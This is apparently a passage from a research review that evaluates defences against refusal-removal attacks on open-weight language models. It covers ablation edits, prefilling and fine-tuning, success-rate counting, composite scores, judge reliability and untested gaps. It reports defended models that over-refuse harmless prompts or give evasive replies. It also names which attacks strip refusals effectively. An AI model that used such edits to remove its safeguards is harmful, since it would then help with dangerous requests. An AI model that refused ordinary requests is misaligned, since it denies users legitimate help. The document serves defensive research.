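The abliteration figures for TAR and SEAM depend on how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. A request counted as answered if any of 96 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered it. This way of counting can make many weak attacks look like one strong attack. If each version answered a random 4 percent of requests, independently of the others, the chance that at least one version would answer a given request would be

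1 − 0.96⁹⁶ ≈ 0.98.

The team therefore also measured success with fewer edits. They picked some edits at random and others because those had worked well on a separate set of requests. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Defence and requests | One random edit | One chosen edit | Five chosen edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
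| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13 | 30 | 47 | 68 |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

A tester should report both the success rate of the best single edit and the combined rate, which counts a request as answered if any of the edited copies answers it. On AdvBench, one well-chosen edit makes SEAM answer 84 percent of requests, so its failure there does not depend on combining results. For TAR on BeaverTails, the combined rate is 26 percent but the best single edit reached only 6 percent, so most of the measured failure comes from combining. An attacker who keeps 96 edited copies and can recognise a good answer gets the combined rate, while someone who downloads one edited model gets the single-edit rate.

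TAR's figures are also less certain than SEAM's. The paper gives 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another for what it describes as the same full search on HarmBench. On BeaverTails, TAR let through 26 percent here but 83 percent in the comparison of fine-tuning defences, which used a different judge. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4.

### Fitting the attack to the finished model

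Training changes a model's activations, so a direction computed before training may miss the new refusal signal. Brugere and colleagues therefore recompute the direction on each defended model. Heretic runs its own search, but for three of the edits they then try different layers and keep the one where the edit removes the most refusals while disturbing harmless answers least.

A defence can look stronger than it is if the attack used to test it shares one of its assumptions. INSEP blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, which is also where the benchmark's attackers measure it. When attackers could search the last five tokens instead, the worst harm score on Llama 3.2 1B rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions brought it down to 0.13, but took more than three times as many steps. The undefended model scored 0.80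 under the same search, so INSEP trained only on the last token still gave considerable protection.

The team also tried removing a direction that better separates harmful from harmless requests. With INSEP applied to Llama 3.2 1B, the usual difference-in-means direction separated them no better than chance, but a linear classifier that accounts for the normal variation in activations still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9 percent of the time. Removing this classifier's direction gave a harm score of 0.40 on the undefended model but only 0.04 on the defended one. The direction probably reflects what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. An operator could therefore expect a retrained harm detector to work on this model, even though the old one may fail.

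Adaptive testing should include both recomputing known attacks and having someone who knows how the defence works try to design a new one. Baser and colleagues used this second approach to find the weakness of HandoffGuard, their correction for translated caches. No attacker in the INSEP benchmark designed a new attack against INSEP, so INSEP's low harm scores are good evidence that it withstands today's removal tools, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker who studies INSEP itself.

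### Repeating over seeds

Chance affects both the defence and the attack, for example through the order of the training data or the prompts used to estimate a direction, so Brugere and colleagues built every defended model three times. They ran ordinary ablation, the affine edit and the multi-direction edit three times on each version, and Heretic and prefilling once. That makes 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model.

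Some defences varied enormously. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP had an overall score of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.016, while AMRA had a score of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.197. The standard deviation between single AMRA runs was therefore about

0.197 × √3 ≈ 0.34.

AMRA draws its substitute directions at random, so a single run could easily have ranked it second or last among the seven. Latent adversarial training was also unstable, and in some runs it produced a model that refused almost everything.

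Someone choosing between methods needs several training runs of each. A publisher should repeat the attacks on the exact weights it will release and keep the worst result. Both need enough test requests, because a model that gives harmful answers to 3 percent of requests still has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving none in a test of 100.

### Scoring more than harm

Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests and gives 10 harmful answers, 60 clear refusals and 30 pieces of gibberish. Someone who counts only harmful answers will report that the model was safe 90 percent of the time, but it refused only 60 percent of the requests. The gibberish may mean that the edit was too strong. With a gentler edit, the attacker might get fluent answers to some or all of those 30 requests, which could raise the harmful share to as much as 40 percent.

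A tester should measure how coherent the model's answers are both before and after the attack. Incoherent answers that appear only after the attack are a problem for the attacker, but if the released model already gives them to ordinary users, they are a problem for the publisher.

A coherent answer can still be useless. After ART training, Llama 3.2 1B often replied in fluent English that it did not understand the question. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measure directness, the share of answers that address the request. With ART, this model's directness was only 67 percent. They also tested 163 cases where the model had evaded a harmful request in this way, and a follow-up message insisting on an answer never produced a harmful one.

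XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues) contains 80,000 prompts that models tend to refuse unnecessarily, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

Testers also need to measure the model's ability directly. Heretic limits damage by checking how much an edit changes the probabilities for the first token of harmless answers, but Young found no correlation between the size of this change and the loss of ability. One edit of Gemma 4 31B stayed within the limit but lowered the model's score on a coding test by 53 points. An attacker would get little programming help from that model, even if it rarely refused.

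The INSEP benchmark combines its measures into one score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA had an average harm of 0.063. Its lowest quality measure was directness, at 0.527, and its MMLU score fell from 78.2 to 66.3. Its composite score was therefore

0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.42.

The undefended model had eight times as much harm as AMRA, at 0.504, but its lowest quality measure was 0.949, so it scores 0.496 × 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.47. AMRA ranks below it because nearly half of AMRA's answers were incoherent or missed the question.

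The composite rewards a model that stays useful and resists most attacks, which may not be what a publisher needs. A perfectly useful model with a harm score of 0.4 gets the same 0.6 as a harmless model that refuses 40 percent of ordinary requests. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the first result is clearly worse. The formula also leaves out how often the model clearly refuses harmful requests, so that rate needs to be reported separately.

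Averaging over attacks can hide a complete failure. The team tuned circuit breakers on Qwen2.5 7B over 100 training runs, and one of the resulting models scored 0.76. Four attacks gave harm scores of about 0.03 or less, but plain ablation gave 0.824. If one counts only the worst attack, as a real attacker would, the score is

(1 − 0.824) × 0.935 × 0.995 ≈ 0.16.

### The ranking and where each defence failed

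Brugere and colleagues report the composite both ways. The scores below are averages over the models, except in the last column, which gives the lowest value any one model reached on coherence, directness or the share of harmless prompts accepted.

| Defence | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Average harm | Lowest quality on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
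| Circuit breakers | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Booster | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| AMRA | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

INSEP ranked first on all eight models by average score across attacks, and on seven of the eight by score under the worst attack. Every other defence scored lower than having no defence on at least two of the models.

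INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where harm scores were between 0.23 and 0.37 under all five attacks. On Phi-4 it resisted the attacks almost completely, but the defended model refused 22 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with 10 percent for the original model. The multi-direction edit was the most successful attack on four of the eight INSEP models, which is consistent with INSEP blurring only one direction at a time.

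Circuit breakers made almost no difference on the two Qwen models. On Mistral 7B they kept the harm score at about 0.01, but more than a third of the answers were incoherent. ART made Phi-4 much easier to attack with ordinary ablation, raising the harm score from 0.10 to 0.52. Latent adversarial training made Llama 3.2 1B refuse 87 percent of harmless prompts. Only 10 percent of Mistral 7B's answers were coherent with Booster, and 19 percent of Gemma 2 2B's were coherent with AMRA.

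The most surprising result is that average harm was higher with ReFAT than without it, although the models stayed useful. On Phi-4, the harm score under ordinary ablation rose from 0.10 to 0.82. ReFAT has no public code, so the team rebuilt it from the paper, and a flaw in their version could explain part of the failure. The same applies to ART and AMRA.

The ranking also calls for caution because INSEP's developers chose the attacks, the score and the settings. They ran most of the other defences at the settings published by each defence's own developers. When they tuned four of these defences on Qwen2.5 7B, the best score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76 and AMRA's rose from 0.42 to 0.74. None of the four overtook INSEP's untuned 0.86, so its lead on this model does not depend on poor tuning. Unlike most of the others, INSEP trains against prefilling, but it would still lead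 by 0.79 to 0.54 if prefilling were excluded from the score. ART's developers designed it to be added to another defence, but the benchmark tests it alone.

A publisher can reasonably try INSEP first for a new open-weight model of this size, but an independent group needs to repeat the comparison before publishers can rely on the size of INSEP's lead. The seven defences compared did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusals or the decoy defence.

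### How reliable the judges are

Nobody can read tens of thousands of answers, so testers use automatic judges. The simplest is keyword matching, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot". WildGuard is a model trained to label prompts and answers, and some testers fine-tune a judge of their own. Researchers often describe how well a judge agrees with people by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

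Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If people label 90 of 100 answers as refusals and a broken judge labels all 100 as refusals, the judge agrees with them 90 percent of the time. Chance agreement is also 90 percent, so kappa is 0.

Young cites an earlier comparison in which agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judges. If half of the answers were refusals, these values would correspond to about 69, 81 and 91 percent agreement. Agreement also depends on which answers are judged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a kappa of 0.80 for keyword matching and 0.93 for WildGuard on its models' answers to XSTest prompts.

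Edited models seem harder to judge. In Young's tests, keyword matching and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.73 on the original models, 0.39 on the models he had edited and 0.18 on edited models that other people had published. One reason is that an edited model may answer a harmful request in full and add a warning near the end, which keyword matching counts as a refusal. When keyword matching covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate but still differed by 7 points on a typical model. Young had no human labels, so he could not tell which method was right.

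A judge that reads the whole answer can also mistake compliance for refusal. Brugere and colleagues had a language model label answers to 500 harmful prompts from Llama 3.2 1B with INSEP, and it labelled 392 of them as refusals. They then read the answers on which this judge and keyword matching disagreed, and 40 of the supposed refusals contained some or all of the harmful content. Keyword matching made only 12 errors among the same disagreements. On the ART version of the model, keyword matching did worse than the judge because it missed 163 evasive replies. The benchmark also uses this judge to rate coherence and directness, but it uses the refusal labels only to measure over-refusal. A separate classifier produces the harm scores, so the judge's mistakes do not affect them.

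*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found errors in the same direction. One of its researchers labelled 100 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The study's two judges agreed with each other on 89 answers, and the researcher agreed with them on 81 of those. In seven of the remaining eight, the judges labelled as a full or partial refusal what the researcher labelled as compliance, an error that makes a model look safer than it is.

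A clear definition of compliance helps. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology. They collected more than 7,000 human judgments and found that fine-tuned judge models with 7 billion parameters agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as far larger models did. One pass over their test set took about ten seconds on a single GPU, so there is no need to rely on keyword matching to save computing time.

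Young recommends at least two automatic judges and a human check of 100 answers on which they disagree. If a judge is wrong in about 10 percent of such cases, a sample of this size measures the error rate to within

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. He would also have people read 50 answers on which the judges agree, because two judges can make the same mistake. The judges should preferably come from developers unconnected with the model. WildGuard and the OLMo models share a developer and some training prompts. When Young used a judge from another developer, the gap between the newer and older OLMo models after direction-based edits shrank from 37 to 32 points.

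### Which defences researchers have tested for each kind of access

Most of the evidence concerns edits along a direction, so an operator who accepts caches from other models has far fewer tested defences to choose from. In the table below, a gap is something the listed work did not test or a weakness it did not fix. Other researchers may have studied these gaps.

| Access | Defences tested | Gaps |
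|---|---|---|
| Text only | Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT, DeepRefusal, HARC, activation capping, an added instruction to refuse | Long conversations with an attacking model, except for circuit breakers and the added instruction |
| Text and the start of the answer | INSEP, ART, latent adversarial training, DeepRefusal | Reasoning text supplied by another agent |
| Shared internal state | Mapper alignment, VReparo, HandoffGuard | Target models trained with ReFAT or similar methods; a guard that holds when the attacker knows its weights |
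| Live activations | Latent adversarial training, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and circuit breakers against ablation; detection training against added vectors | ReFAT and DeepRefusal against added vectors |
| Weights, edited along a direction | The seven defences in the INSEP benchmark; extended refusals, representation bending, decoys, *Bait-and-Recover* | INSEP against directions learned by gradient descent; INSEP and decoys in the same comparison |
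| Weights, changed in other ways | TAR, SEAM and other fine-tuning defences; the seven INSEP benchmark defences in one small fine-tuning test | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation; a defence that reliably withstands fine-tuning |
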